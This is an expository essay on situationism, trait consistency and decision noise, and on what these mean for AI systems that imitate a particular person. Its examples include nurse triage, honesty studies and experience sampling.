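# Situational influence and noise in human decisions, and whether a person has a fixed policy to imitate

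## What it would mean for a person to have a fixed policy

One way to specify how a machine should behave is to have it do what a particular person would do. Such a system, called an imitator, usually learns from records of the person's past decisions. This approach assumes that the person has a settled way of deciding, which two bodies of research call into question. Situationism, a position in psychology and philosophy, holds that small changes in circumstance alter what people do. Psychologists who study noise in judgement find that people contradict themselves on identical questions.

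Suppose an imitator has to decide as a particular nurse on a medical helpline would. Callers describe their symptoms, and she decides whether each of them should see another professional the same day. Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, modelled 3,948 such decisions by 150 nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's national helpline. The nurses chose same-day care, the cautious option, in 77.9% of calls, but the rate rose with the time since a nurse's last break. In the model, a caller's chance of a same-day referral is 75.4% just after one break and 82.0% just before the next, about two hours later. Breaks fall at different times on different days, so a caller whom the nurse sends to a doctor on Tuesday might have been told to rest at home if they had called with the same symptoms at the same hour on Wednesday. It is then unclear which decision the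 imitator should copy.

Fatigue may not be what changes the nurse's decisions. Allan and colleagues had no data on what the callers said, so the calls before a break may have differed from the calls after one, although the nurses could not choose their callers. A larger Swedish study, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses and found no effect of fatigue, either late in a shift or before a break. In each of its four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it did. Even without fatigue, the imitator faces the same difficulty whenever something irrelevant to the caller affects the nurse's decisions, or whenever they vary for no reason at all.

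A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each possible action. The situation is the features the person is responding to, such as the caller's symptoms, who is asking and what is at stake. A circumstance is something present at the time of the decision that seems irrelevant to what the person should do, such as hurry, mood or the hours since lunch.

The border between situation and circumstance is a matter of judgement. A late hour is a circumstance if it only makes the nurse tired, but part of the situation if it means the local surgery has closed. An observer also can't always see what a person is responding to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a distinction, central to the psychologist Walter Mischel's work, between the features an outsider would list (place, time, event) and the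 features that have meaning for the person. A man who takes criticism badly may react to it the same way at the bowling alley and at the office, so what an outsider would record as two situations is one situation for him.

The claim that a person has a fixed policy has content only once we specify which features make two situations the same. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) lets a policy depend on everything that has happened so far, which suits its proofs. But a person's whole history never repeats, so under that definition any sequence of behaviour fits some fixed policy, and saying that a person has one tells us nothing about them.

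### Three claims under one name

Even then, "she has a fixed policy" can mean three things:

- (a) She takes the same action every time in the same situation.
- (b) She has the same probabilities of taking each action every time in the same situation, whatever the circumstances.
- (c) She shows the same character across different situations.

If s is the situation and c is the circumstance, claim (b) is that P(action | s, c) = P(action | s) for every c. Claim (a) is the special case in which one action has probability 1, so evidence against (b) is also evidence against (a), but not vice versa.

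One way to test claim (a) is to ask the same person the same question twice. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* did this with senior medical students and junior doctors, who sorted written emergencies by urgency. When a case was repeated, they gave it the same level 74% of the time and a level no more than one step away 97% of the time. Taken strictly, claim (a) fails for about a quarter of the repeats, though most of those answers moved by only one level.

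Repeating a question tests a person's consistency only if the question stays the same, and it may not if the description lacks detail. In one comparison of triage scales, nurses' agreement with their own earlier ratings had a kappa of only 0.33 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect). *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones*, a comment on that comparison, attributes part of the low agreement to the written cases. If a case leaves out the vital signs, a nurse has to imagine them, and she may imagine different ones each time. This explanation is plausible, but the comment does not prove it. *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale* reports a kappa of 0.871 for nurses in Saudi Arabia, so agreement is not always as low as 0.33.

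Repeating a question can never by itself refute claim (b), because constant probabilities produce varying answers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda imagine a travel agent who recommends restaurants to fussy clients. For each client she mixes the options by feel, perhaps with a vegetarian menu on two nights out of three and a Michelin star every night, and she could not write down the probabilities. Although her choices constantly violate claim (a), they satisfy claim (b) exactly. An imitator that always made her most frequent choice would lose the clients, because they want variety from night to night.

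A circumstance counts against claim (b) if it shifts the odds while the situation stays the same. The Scottish figures would be evidence of this if the callers before and after breaks were alike, but they would be evidence about nurses on average and hardly about any one nurse. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it takes roughly 600 calls before breaks and 600 after to tell 75.4% from 82.0% (for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold). Each nurse in the study took about 26 incoming calls.

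Hidden features make claim (b) even harder to judge, because someone who has only the record cannot tell a person who strictly follows a rule based on a missing feature from a person who varies by chance. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an example in which a drone films highway drivers from above. The drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, but the footage does not show that light. A driver who brakes whenever it comes on would look, in the footage, like someone who brakes on a whim. The tail light is part of the situation, since it bears on whether to brake, but an unrecorded mood would have the same effect on the data.

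Testing claim (c) requires observing a person in different situations. Philosophers call a disposition that holds across widely different situations a global trait, and one that holds only within a narrow kind of situation a local trait. A nurse who is cautious on the telephone at work and reckless with her savings is evidence against claim (c), but not against (a) or (b). If she is cautious at work every time and reckless with money every time, her policy is fixed, because the definition requires a rule that covers each situation, and that rule can prescribe different behavior in different situations.

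Evidence on claim (c) is usually reported as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to +1 that describes how well one measurement predicts another across a group of people. At +1 the two rise together perfectly, at 0 neither helps predict the other, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. By one common conversion, a correlation of .40 means that a forecaster will predict a yes-or-no outcome correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

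That conversion comes from *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, which also warns that such correlations measure only how consistently people rank relative to one another. A correlation can be high even when everyone's behavior changes completely from one situation to another. For example, almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party is probably also the most talkative person in the queue. The ranking may be enough for choosing an employee, but imitating a particular guest also requires knowing how much she talks in the queue.

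### How psychologists divide up the variation

Variance is a measure of how widely a set of scores spreads around its average. Psychologists divide it into parts to see how much of the spread belongs to people and how much to situations. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, explains the method with an invented table of three people's anxiety in three situations:

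| | Speech | First date | Funeral | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Situation's average | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Person 1 is about 0.8 more anxious than the overall average of 5.9, which is a difference between people. Anxiety at funerals is about 1.4 higher than in the average situation, which is a difference between situations. If these were the only influences, Person 1 would score 5.9 + 0.8 + 1.4 = 8.1 at a funeral, but she scores 9. The extra 0.9 is her own reaction to funerals, beyond her general anxiety and the average effect of funerals. Psychologists call this a person × situation interaction.

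One score in each cell is not enough to tell whether that 0.9 will recur, so we need to measure Person 1 at a second funeral. If she again scores well above 8.1, the part of the excess that recurs is attributed to her reaction to funerals, and the rest goes into an unexplained remainder. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, which applies the same method to doctors in simulated emergencies, includes in this remainder both the more complicated interactions and everything else unexplained. A large remainder is therefore weak evidence that people decide at random.

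Claim (c) predicts stable differences between people. Large person × situation interactions count against a simple version of (c) but don't affect (a) or (b), since someone who dreads every funeral and enjoys every speech is completely regular. Only the remaining variance can count against (a), and it counts against (b) only if circumstances account for some of it. Differences between situations are compatible with all three claims, but where they make up nearly all the variance, it hardly matters whom the imitator copies.

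Lakey gives figures for anxiety questionnaires from the psychologists Endler and Hunt. Across 22 samples, differences between people accounted for 8% of the variance, differences between situations for 7%, and people's particular reactions to particular situations for 17%. Roughly two thirds of the variance was not accounted for by any of these. More recently, in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024) showed standard pictures and videos of situations to samples of 622 and 818 people. They again found large person-by-situation interactions, but had little success in explaining them from people's trait scores. For an imitator, this means that a personality profile is a poor guide to which situations will make a person react unusually.

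In *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system* (Henning, Lydersen and Døllner, 2016), 19 Norwegian nurses rated the urgency of 20 written cases of sick children, and 12 of them rated the same cases again nine months later. Of a total variance of 0.769 in the ratings, differences between cases accounted for 0.627, differences between nurses' average ratings for 0.002, and the remainder for 0.139. On these cases, imitating one nurse would be almost the same as imitating any other.

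Two features of the study make that result more likely. The nurses worked from a system with set thresholds for vital signs, and the cases ranged from children who needed a doctor at once to children who could wait for hours. With twenty similar cases, differences between cases would have accounted for a smaller share of the variance, even if no nurse had changed her habits. The model also had no term for a nurse's consistent view of a particular kind of case, so the remainder of 0.139 combines such views with chance. Shares of variance apply only to the people and cases studied.

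### Where no record exists

An imitator does not need a theory of the person when the cases are familiar. If the nurse has taken four hundred calls about earache, the imitator can match how often she chose each course of action, including the effects of circumstances. For a call unlike any on record, the imitator has to infer what she would do from her choices in other cases. That requires something in her that carries over, either a character in the sense of claim (c) or at least a lasting pattern in how she reacts.

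*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for building AI systems that do what their users want, accepts that an agent that imitates well-behaved humans closely enough should behave well too, as long as it keeps this up in novel situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this is hard. In an unfamiliar setting, an imitator that weighs every policy consistent with the person's recorded behavior must give real probability to actions the person would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out.

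Whether a person has a fixed policy matters more as the system imitating them becomes more powerful. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. One can object that no human has ever held power over all the others, so we have no record of how anyone behaves with it. A prediction that someone would show restraint in that position has to be based on behavior in very different situations, and researchers who study character and noise disagree about how reliable such predictions are.

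Situationists, including the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, hold that situations shape conduct more than character does, and that most people lack traits broad enough to make them behave consistently well or badly across different kinds of situation. Defenders of personality hold that people remain stable across situations, either in how they differ from one another or in their own patterns of reaction. Researchers on noise hold that a person's judgement of the same case varies for reasons unrelated to the case.

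## The case that situations matter more than character

The evidence for situationism goes back to the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal while nobody seemed to be watching. A pupil might mark her own test with the answers in front of her, unaware that the researchers had already copied her paper. Or she might handle coins that she could easily pocket. If honesty were a global trait, a pupil who didn't change her wrong answers usually wouldn't take the coins either.

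The results, published in 1928, showed only a weak connection between a child's honesty in one test and in another. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) gives a correlation of .23 between honesty in one situation and honesty in another, the average usually quoted for Hartshorne and May's tests. At that correlation, if one child behaves more honestly than another in one test, the chance that she will do so again in the next is about 57%, by the standard formula for normally distributed scores. When the psychologists Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett asked people to estimate this chance, they typically answered about 80%.

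Theodore Newcomb got an even lower figure for sociability. In a 1929 study, he kept daily records on 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals and how often he played alone. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the average correlation across situations was about .14, and that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave the study of personality for social psychology.

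Both studies observed children, whose characters may still be forming. Any single test is also a rough measure, which pulls a correlation towards zero. Roger Burton's 1963 reanalysis of the honesty data found that the children behaved somewhat consistently across situations. Even so, the low correlation, including the effect of measurement error, is the one that applies when predicting one particular act from another.

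### A ceiling for traits, and one for situations

Mischel brought findings like these together in his book *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He noticed that questionnaire scores for any trait repeatedly correlated at only .20 to .30 with anything researchers measured by other means. He called this figure the "personality coefficient". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so even a correlation of .30 leaves 91% of the variance in people's conduct unexplained. Nisbett later raised the upper limit to .40, which still leaves 84% unexplained.

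Mischel says he meant that researchers were looking for consistency in the wrong place, though most personality psychologists took the book as an attempt to discredit their field. Researchers expected a person's rank among others to stay the same everywhere, and they treated the effect of situations as error. In a 1973 paper he proposed to explain behavior by how a person interprets a situation and by what she expects, wants and can make herself do. On that view, there is no reason to expect her to behave the same way in two situations that mean different things to her. He blames the long dispute that followed on the assumption that the more a person's character explains, the less her situation can.

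A low ceiling for traits does not show that situations are more powerful, since their effects may be just as small. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer went back to the data of some famous experiments and expressed the effect of each situation as a correlation. Funder gives the figures in his W. W. Norton chapter:

| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
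| Incentive | Attitude change | −.36 |
| Hurry | Helping | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | .36 |

All five effects are close to the supposed ceiling for traits, and they come from classic experiments with unusually strong results. The chapter also cites a 2003 review of social psychology in which the average situational effect was .21, with about two thirds of effects between .06 and .36.

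Funder and Ozer's comparison shows that we can't conclude situations predict behavior well just because traits predict it poorly. It doesn't make single acts any easier to predict. The situational effects still aren't trivial. Under the conversion that equates a correlation of .40 with 70% correct forecasts, .40 is also the difference between 70% of people helping in one condition and 30% in another. The comparison is also rough, because the size of a situational effect depends on how strongly the experimenter manipulated the situation.

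Doris replies in a note that critics, including Funder and Ozer, have tried to attribute to situationists the view that personal dispositions have no effect, when situationists accept that different people sometimes behave very differently in nearly the same situation. This answers only part of the objection, because Doris also holds that differences between situations explain more of the variation in behavior across a population than differences between people do. Effects of equal size don't support that claim, and neither do Endler and Hunt's anxiety questionnaires, in which people and situations accounted for nearly equal shares of the variance. The comparison doesn't undermine his other main claim, that people lack traits robust enough to hold up under contrary pressure, because that claim depends only on how poorly one act predicts another.

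### Harman's and Doris's argument

Gilbert Harman, in papers from 1999 on, and John Doris, in the 1998 paper and a 2002 book, *Lack of Character*, turned these findings against virtue ethics. That is the family of moral theories, going back to Aristotle, that start from the character of a good person. Their argument concerns global traits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two conditions that Doris's book sets for one:

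- **Consistency:** the trait reliably shows in what the person does across widely different situations that call for it, including situations that make it hard to act on.
- **Stability:** the trait reliably shows on repeated occasions of a similar kind.

Someone who never overeats in restaurants meets the stability condition. To meet the consistency condition, she must also be temperate at home, at airports, with friends, alone, and when tempted by drink. Consistency is a form of claim (c), that a person has the same character across different situations. A local trait requires only stability.

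The argument runs as follows:

1. If most people had the traditional virtues or vices, understood as global traits, then well-designed experiments would show most people acting as those traits require.
2. Well-designed experiments do not show this.
3. So most people do not have the traditional virtues or vices.
4. Aristotelian virtue ethics assumes that most people do have them, or could come close.
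5. So Aristotelian virtue ethics depends on a false picture of people.

Harman and Doris support premise 2 mainly with studies of helping and harming, in which a coin found in a phone booth, a few minutes' hurry, a passive stranger or an insistent experimenter changed what many people did. *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of Doris's 2002 book, explains that the problem is that helping depends on things that seem far too slight to matter, not that people rarely help. A compassionate person would help with or without the coin, and a callous one would walk past either way, so the results count against widespread vice as well as widespread virtue.

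These experiments generally observed each person once, so we never see the same shopper both with and without a coin. We can still learn something about individuals. Suppose chance decides who finds a coin, and 70% of the finders help compared with 30% of the others. Then at least 40% of people would have acted differently if their luck had been different or, if people act partly at random, finding a coin raised their average probability of helping by 40 percentage points. A coin has no bearing on whether someone needs help, so it is a circumstance, and this shift is evidence against claim (b), that a person's probabilities stay the same whatever the circumstances. But we cannot tell from the experiment which people would have acted differently, and anyone imitating one person needs to know whether she is among them.

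The two philosophers claim less than their critics sometimes suppose. Doris accepts that people behave in stable ways over time in similar situations, and that a few people may be truly virtuous, since no experiment could rule that out. In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior* he allows that people probably help friends and family more reliably than strangers, but he attributes this largely to the situation, because relationships bring affection and an expectation of favors returned. This makes situationism harder to refute, because if a person's attachments are part of her situation, so is much of what most of us would call her character.

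In 1999 Harman wrote that there might be no such thing as character. He softened this position in *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), where he says that social psychology does not demonstrate that there is no such thing, but should make us less confident that character traits obviously exist. He suggests they seem obvious because we commit what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, in which we explain an action by the agent's character and overlook subtle features of the situation as the agent saw it.

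Harman and Doris also draw different practical lessons, as Upton (2009) explains in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*. Harman would have us stop talking about character and work on changing the situations people face. Doris would keep the language of character but add local traits, such as being compassionate when not in a hurry, or honest when an authority figure is present.

### The replies

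Some philosophers deny premise 2 because they think the experiments measure compassion badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes problems in replicating the phone-booth study and reports the objection that laboratory emergencies are artificial. In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, Doris argues in his defense that he relies on a pattern across many studies, that the phone-booth study took place in ordinary surroundings, and that it called for only slight help, so he is not holding people to a heroic standard.

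Even if the critics are right about the staged emergencies, we would lose one reason for thinking people inconsistent without gaining any reason for thinking them consistent. The low correlations for honesty and sociability would remain, since they didn't come from staged emergencies. The critics could fairly reply that those correlations are not direct evidence about compassion. Generalizing from one virtue to others is a weak point in the argument, whether the inference runs from compassion to other virtues or from other virtues to compassion.

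Other critics accept the experimental results but interpret them differently. They argue that Milgram's participants had compassion but obedience outweighed it, and that a bystander who took her cue from a calm stranger was showing trust. If a person always ranks her virtues in the same order, an imitator who knows the order can predict what she will do when those virtues conflict. But the imitator can learn the order only from cases where they conflicted, so a long record of kindness that nothing opposed would not reveal it.

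Competing virtues also don't explain every case. An empty coin slot doesn't seem to bring any virtue into play. The hurried students who walked past a man slumped in a doorway may have felt a duty to be punctual, but it was a duty to an experimenter they had just met, who was paying them $2.50. *Moral Character, Moral Behavior* argues that they probably didn't give this duty much weight.

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued in 2005 that people's beliefs and feelings explain the behavior that situationists had attributed to "situational forces". In their view, someone who hears a crash next door while a stranger sits unconcerned beside her is confused and afraid of embarrassing herself, and she doesn't realize how strong that fear is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still accept that morally insignificant features of a situation influence conduct.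 They seem to believe that people have character traits, but not that these traits amount to virtues.

This explanation helps an imitator with new situations, because one can ask of any situation whether stepping in would be embarrassing. A list of past influences, such as coins and hurry, gives no guidance about the next one. But the explanation mostly predicts what people in general do. To apply it to one person, we would have to know how easily she is embarrassed, and if Sabini and Silver are right that people underestimate the fear of embarrassment, we can't learn that by asking her what she would do.

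Aristotle's defenders most often reply that virtue was always rare. Plato thought so, and Aristotle wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear the penalties. A moral theory can describe what we should aim at even if few of us get there, so premise 4 fails. Doris thinks this defense makes virtue ethics less appealing, because much of its recent appeal came from its promise of a lifelike account of how people develop and act. He also points out that it is an empirical question whether people behave better when they try to emulate rare exemplars.

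The reply may help defend virtue ethics, but it doesn't help with prediction, because those who make it can accept that most people's conduct is as changeable as the situationists say. Imitating one of the few virtuous people instead would require identifying one first. Doris notes that regular good behavior in undemanding situations is not a sign of virtue, because virtue is supposed to withstand pressure. The evidence would have to include occasions when doing right was difficult, and most people's records probably contain few of them.

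Rachana Kamtekar (2004) objects that the experiments test the wrong idea of character. For Aristotle, a virtue is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately, and requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life. On this view, a person's consistency has to be judged by her own values and plans, so she may look inconsistent to others. For example, a man who lends money to his brother but not to a friend may seem capricious to people who don't know that he thinks loans ruin friendships.

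Harman thinks it matters little whether psychologists share Aristotle's idea of character, as long as their results cast doubt on ordinary beliefs about character or on some version of virtue ethics. Doris responds more specifically to philosophers who locate virtue in how a person sees a situation. Some of the hurried students apparently never registered that the man in the doorway might need help. If so, hurry changed what they perceived as well as what they did, and perception is no steadier than behavior. The evidence for this is the students' own accounts, and people who have just ignored a sick man have a motive to say they didn't notice.

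If Kamtekar's reply is right, someone who knew a person's outlook could predict what that person would do. An imitator with only a record of situations and actions must infer the outlook, and many outlooks will fit the same record. If an outlook can be as complicated as the person's conduct requires, some outlook will fit any sequence of actions, just as some policy will if policies can depend on a whole life history. Like the appeal to rarity, the reply can protect virtue ethics without making it easier to predict what a particular person will do next.

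### What local traits leave an imitator

Evidence for local traits comes from a study, described by Mischel, that observed how conscientiously undergraduates at a Midwestern college behaved over a semester in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Each student's behavior varied greatly between kinds of situations but was stable within each kind. How consistent students thought they were depended on their stability within a kind of situation and was unrelated to how much they varied between kinds. A student who always keeps her lecture notes in order may therefore think of herself as conscientious even if her room is a mess.

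If people are like this, an imitator with enough records of one kind of situation can do well in that kind. Doris says that a reasonably complete inventory of someone's local traits would tell us quite a bit about how to expect them to behave. But the inventory could be very long, because local traits can be as narrow as being helpful when one has just found a coin and someone drops a pile of papers. If ten yes-or-no features like these made a difference, there would be 1,024 combinations to observe, far more than the calls on record for the average nurse in the Scottish helpline study. No one knows in advance which ten features to record, either.

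A person's behavior in one kind of situation is a weak guide to their behavior in another. Mischel and his colleagues observed children at a summer camp over many weeks and found that how aggressive a child was when other children teased him did not strongly predict how aggressive he was when an adult warned him. Observing a person in more varied situations improves prediction, but only up to a point. If behavior in any two situations correlated at .23, a person's average over an unlimited number of situations would still correlate only about .48 (the square root of .23) with a single act in a new one, and an average from one kind of situation would do worse.

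When a person's record doesn't cover a situation, Doris thinks the safest prediction is that they will behave much as most others would in it. An imitator that followed this advice would no longer be imitating that person in particular. In a situation like Milgram's obedience experiment, it would obey because most people did, even if the person it was imitating would have refused.

Most people move within a limited range of situations, so their behavior repeats, and Doris argues that this regularity may come more from the situations than from the people. An imitator tested on another month of the same person's life would therefore pass even if it had learned nothing that applies to new situations. Harman distinguishes traits that merely summarize what a person has done from traits that imply what she would do in situations she has never faced, and he thinks it more reasonable to believe in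 the first kind. An imitator needs the second kind to predict what she would do in unfamiliar situations.

Doris gives the example of a doctor named Wirths, who secretly treated Jewish patients after the Nazis had made it illegal and later became a war criminal at Auschwitz. One case cannot show how common such reversals are. But before Auschwitz, Wirths had sometimes behaved well under pressure, which was supposed to identify a virtuous person, and an imitator trained on his record up to then would have had little reason to predict what he did there.

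## The case for stable traits and stable patterns of behaviour

The correlations that situationists cite compare one act with one other act. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that this is the wrong way to look for traits, because a single act is a poor measure of anything lasting. A teacher judges a pupil's mathematics by the total mark on a test, since a lucky guess or a moment's inattention can decide any one answer. Psychologists can likewise observe many acts and compare the totals, which they call aggregation.

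### Adding up acts

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much aggregation helps. Suppose each act reflects a lasting tendency of the person plus influences peculiar to the occasion, and any two acts correlate at r across a group of people. Tendencies then account for a share r of the variance in single acts, and occasions for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k acts leaves the variance from tendencies as it was but divides the variance from occasions by k, because unrelated influences partly cancel out. The correlation between one average of k acts and another average of k different acts is therefore

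r_k = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If single acts correlate at .2, the sums of two sets of twenty acts correlate at (20 × .2) / (1 + 19 × .2) = 4 / 4.8, or about .83. At .23, the usual figure for Hartshorne and May's honesty tests, the sums would correlate at about .86. So the same data can show that people are inconsistent from one act to the next and that some people are reliably more honest than others over many acts.

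Aggregation helps much less when we use the total to predict one new act. The correlation is then the square root of r × r_k. With r = .2 the two kinds of prediction compare like this:

| Acts observed | Correlation with the total of equally many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

Values in the last column can't exceed .45, just as predictions from the honesty data couldn't exceed .48. Defenders of traits usually have the middle column in mind and situationists the last one, so much of their disagreement is about which prediction matters. Epstein also warned that aggregating inappropriately can lose information and even make a measure less reliable and less valid.

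The averages support a modest form of claim (c), that a person shows the same character across different situations. Over long stretches, people keep roughly the same rank relative to others. The averages don't show whether someone acts the same way each time in one situation. An imitator that applies a person's average to new situations has to assume that those situations resemble the mix in which it observed the person. For a single new situation, the average moves the imitator's prediction only slightly from what most people would do.

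### Doris's objection and the reply

In *Lack of Character*, Doris accepts the comparison with a mathematics test but objects that we often care about one act rather than the total. Parents who hire a babysitter for next Tuesday want to know that she won't harm the children that evening, and a high average for kindness over the past year doesn't settle that. If she did harm them, we would also conclude that she had never been kind in the sense that virtue ethics requires. Averages predict single acts weakly, so on his view they can't show that someone has a virtue. An imitator making one important decision faces the same problem as the parents.

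*Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation* (2017), which draws on the work of the psychologist William Fleeson, replies that averages of a person's behaviour predict extreme acts very well but ordinary ones weakly. It accepts that a virtuous person would never do anything heinous, but uses simulated data to dispute the claim that people with high averages do such things.

A calculation shows how this can be true. Suppose people's tendencies and the influences of occasions both follow bell curves, single acts correlate at .2, and everyone's acts vary equally around their own average. Suppose also that an act counts as very bad if only about one act in 740 is as bad or worse. Someone whose tendency is two standard deviations above the average (better than about 98% of people) would do something very bad roughly 7 times in a million acts. Someone two standard deviations below the average would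 do so about 9 times in a thousand, some 1,400 times as often. The parents would therefore have good reason to choose the babysitter with the better average.

The result depends on those assumptions, above all that terrible acts are the far end of the same curve as everyday ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary situations, but it is much less so for situations such as Milgram's experiment, in which most participants did something that ordinary life hardly ever calls for. An average taken from ordinary weeks includes no such situations, and simulated data can't show how people behave in them. The reply therefore helps an imitator choose between people, or avoid rare lapses in familiar conditions, but it doesn't help much with unprecedented pressure.

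Doris has since restated his case in terms of correlation sizes, writing in a 2022 book that "you can't squeeze robust traits out of r≤.3". Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, objects that Doris relies on a convention under which .1 is small, .3 medium and .5 large. Jacob Cohen, the statistician who proposed these labels, invited readers not to use them if possible. A correlation of .1 can matter a great deal if, for instance, it means fewer suicides.

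Romero thinks Doris is on stronger ground in claiming that personality affects conduct less, and situations more, than people expect. He adds that Doris would need to say how much people expect. Kunda and Nisbett's respondents estimated 80% where the honesty data imply 57%. An imitator's prediction can therefore feel much safer than it is.

### A stable spread

Fleeson's own work starts from the variation that averages remove. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three studies, each lasting two to three weeks, that used experience sampling, in which people record what they are doing or feeling at many moments of everyday life. In one version of this method, described in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004), participants rate several times a day, from 1 to 7, how well each of five traits describes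 their current behaviour: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each person then has a distribution for each trait, which shows how often she acted at each level.

The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. One person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages differed from one another, and about as much as people's emotions vary. But a person's average in one week was almost identical to their average in another, and across people the two correlated at around .9.

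The Spearman-Brown formula shows how these findings are compatible. If single reports correlated at .2, the averages of two sets of 35 reports (five a day for a week) would correlate at .90. A person's weekly average can therefore be very stable even if nobody could predict what she will be like this afternoon.

Fleeson also found that people differ consistently in how much their behaviour varies, how lopsided its distribution is, and how often they go to extremes. An imitator that always behaved at a person's average level would misrepresent her, because it would never be as quiet or as lively as she sometimes is.

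These results came from participants who rated themselves, so the ratings might have varied much more than the behaviour did. The participants also went about their ordinary lives, so a person's average might have stayed the same only because her situations were similar from week to week, which is how Doris explains much of the regularity in people's behaviour. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, addressed both problems by bringing 97 people into a laboratory for 20 hour-long sessions each, where 183 observers rated their behaviour.

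The features of each person's distribution were still highly consistent, with correlations of about .80. Since the researchers controlled the setting, this consistency can't have come from the situations people chose for themselves. Observers' ratings also confirmed that most of the variation was within persons. The consistency is good evidence that habits tied to particular places don't explain all regularity in behaviour. But it was found in a laboratory, and twenty sessions can sample only a small part of what people meet in their lives.

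The number of observations an imitator needs depends on what it is estimating. In *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*, differences between students accounted for a median of only 25.5% of the variance in momentary emotions. The median reliability of a student's average was still .82, which corresponds to about 13 reports per student by the Spearman-Brown formula.

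*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* compared small random samples of a person's mood reports with a benchmark of 40 reports, using 610 people who had given at least 40. The average came close to the benchmark after about 4 reports (an agreement of .9) and settled after about 12, but the spread took about 25. Both studies measured feelings, so the numbers for behaviour may differ. Matching 40 reports from the same study is also easier than predicting a later month. If single acts correlate at .2, the average of 36 acts correlates at .9 with the average of 36 new ones.

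By that standard, the Scottish helpline's 26 or so calls per nurse would be roughly enough to estimate how much an average nurse varies on a graded scale, such as how warmly she speaks to callers. For yes-or-no decisions, the spread adds no information because the average determines it. Once we know that a nurse refers 78% of callers, we also know how much her decisions vary.

A stable distribution of behaviour is weaker than claim (b), that a person has the same probabilities of each action every time in the same situation. The distribution pools all the situations of a week, so it can stay the same even if circumstances affect every act. Suppose the nurse refers more callers when she is due a break. She is due a break every working day, so her weekly referral rate will barely change from one week to the next, even though claim (b) is false of her.

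An imitator that drew its behaviour at random from a person's own distribution would match that person's totals over a month, but it might sit silently through a party and then chatter through a seminar the next morning. To avoid this, it has to account for what makes the person lively on one occasion and quiet on another. In the 2001 studies, how much a person's extraversion varied partly reflected how strongly she reacted to cues relevant to that trait. A later study by Fleeson found that people differ reliably in how their behaviour depends on the features of situations, and that this may partly explain why some vary more than others.

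### A stable pattern: the camp studies

In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) compare averaging a person's behaviour across situations with climate statistics. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would learn little about why the weather changes and couldn't forecast it precisely. Mischel and Shoda looked instead for an if-then signature, a stable pattern of behaving one way in one kind of situation and another way in another.

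Their evidence comes from a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. The researchers first had to decide what counts as one kind of situation. Earlier studies had used places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodwork. Mischel and his colleagues instead asked children and staff to tell them everything about a particular child, and noted the qualifications people added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features stood out: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. From these the researchers chose five situations:

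- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child;
- an adult warned the child;
- an adult punished the child with time out from the group's activity;
- another child made a friendly approach;
- an adult praised the child.

Observers then followed the children for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The researchers scored each child's behaviour in each situation by its distance from the average child's. This removed the general effects of situations, such as most children swearing more when teased than when praised, and left the child's own profile. If traits simply raise or lower behaviour everywhere, the ups and downs in a profile are noise, and a child's profiles from two separate sets of occasions should on average be uncorrelated.

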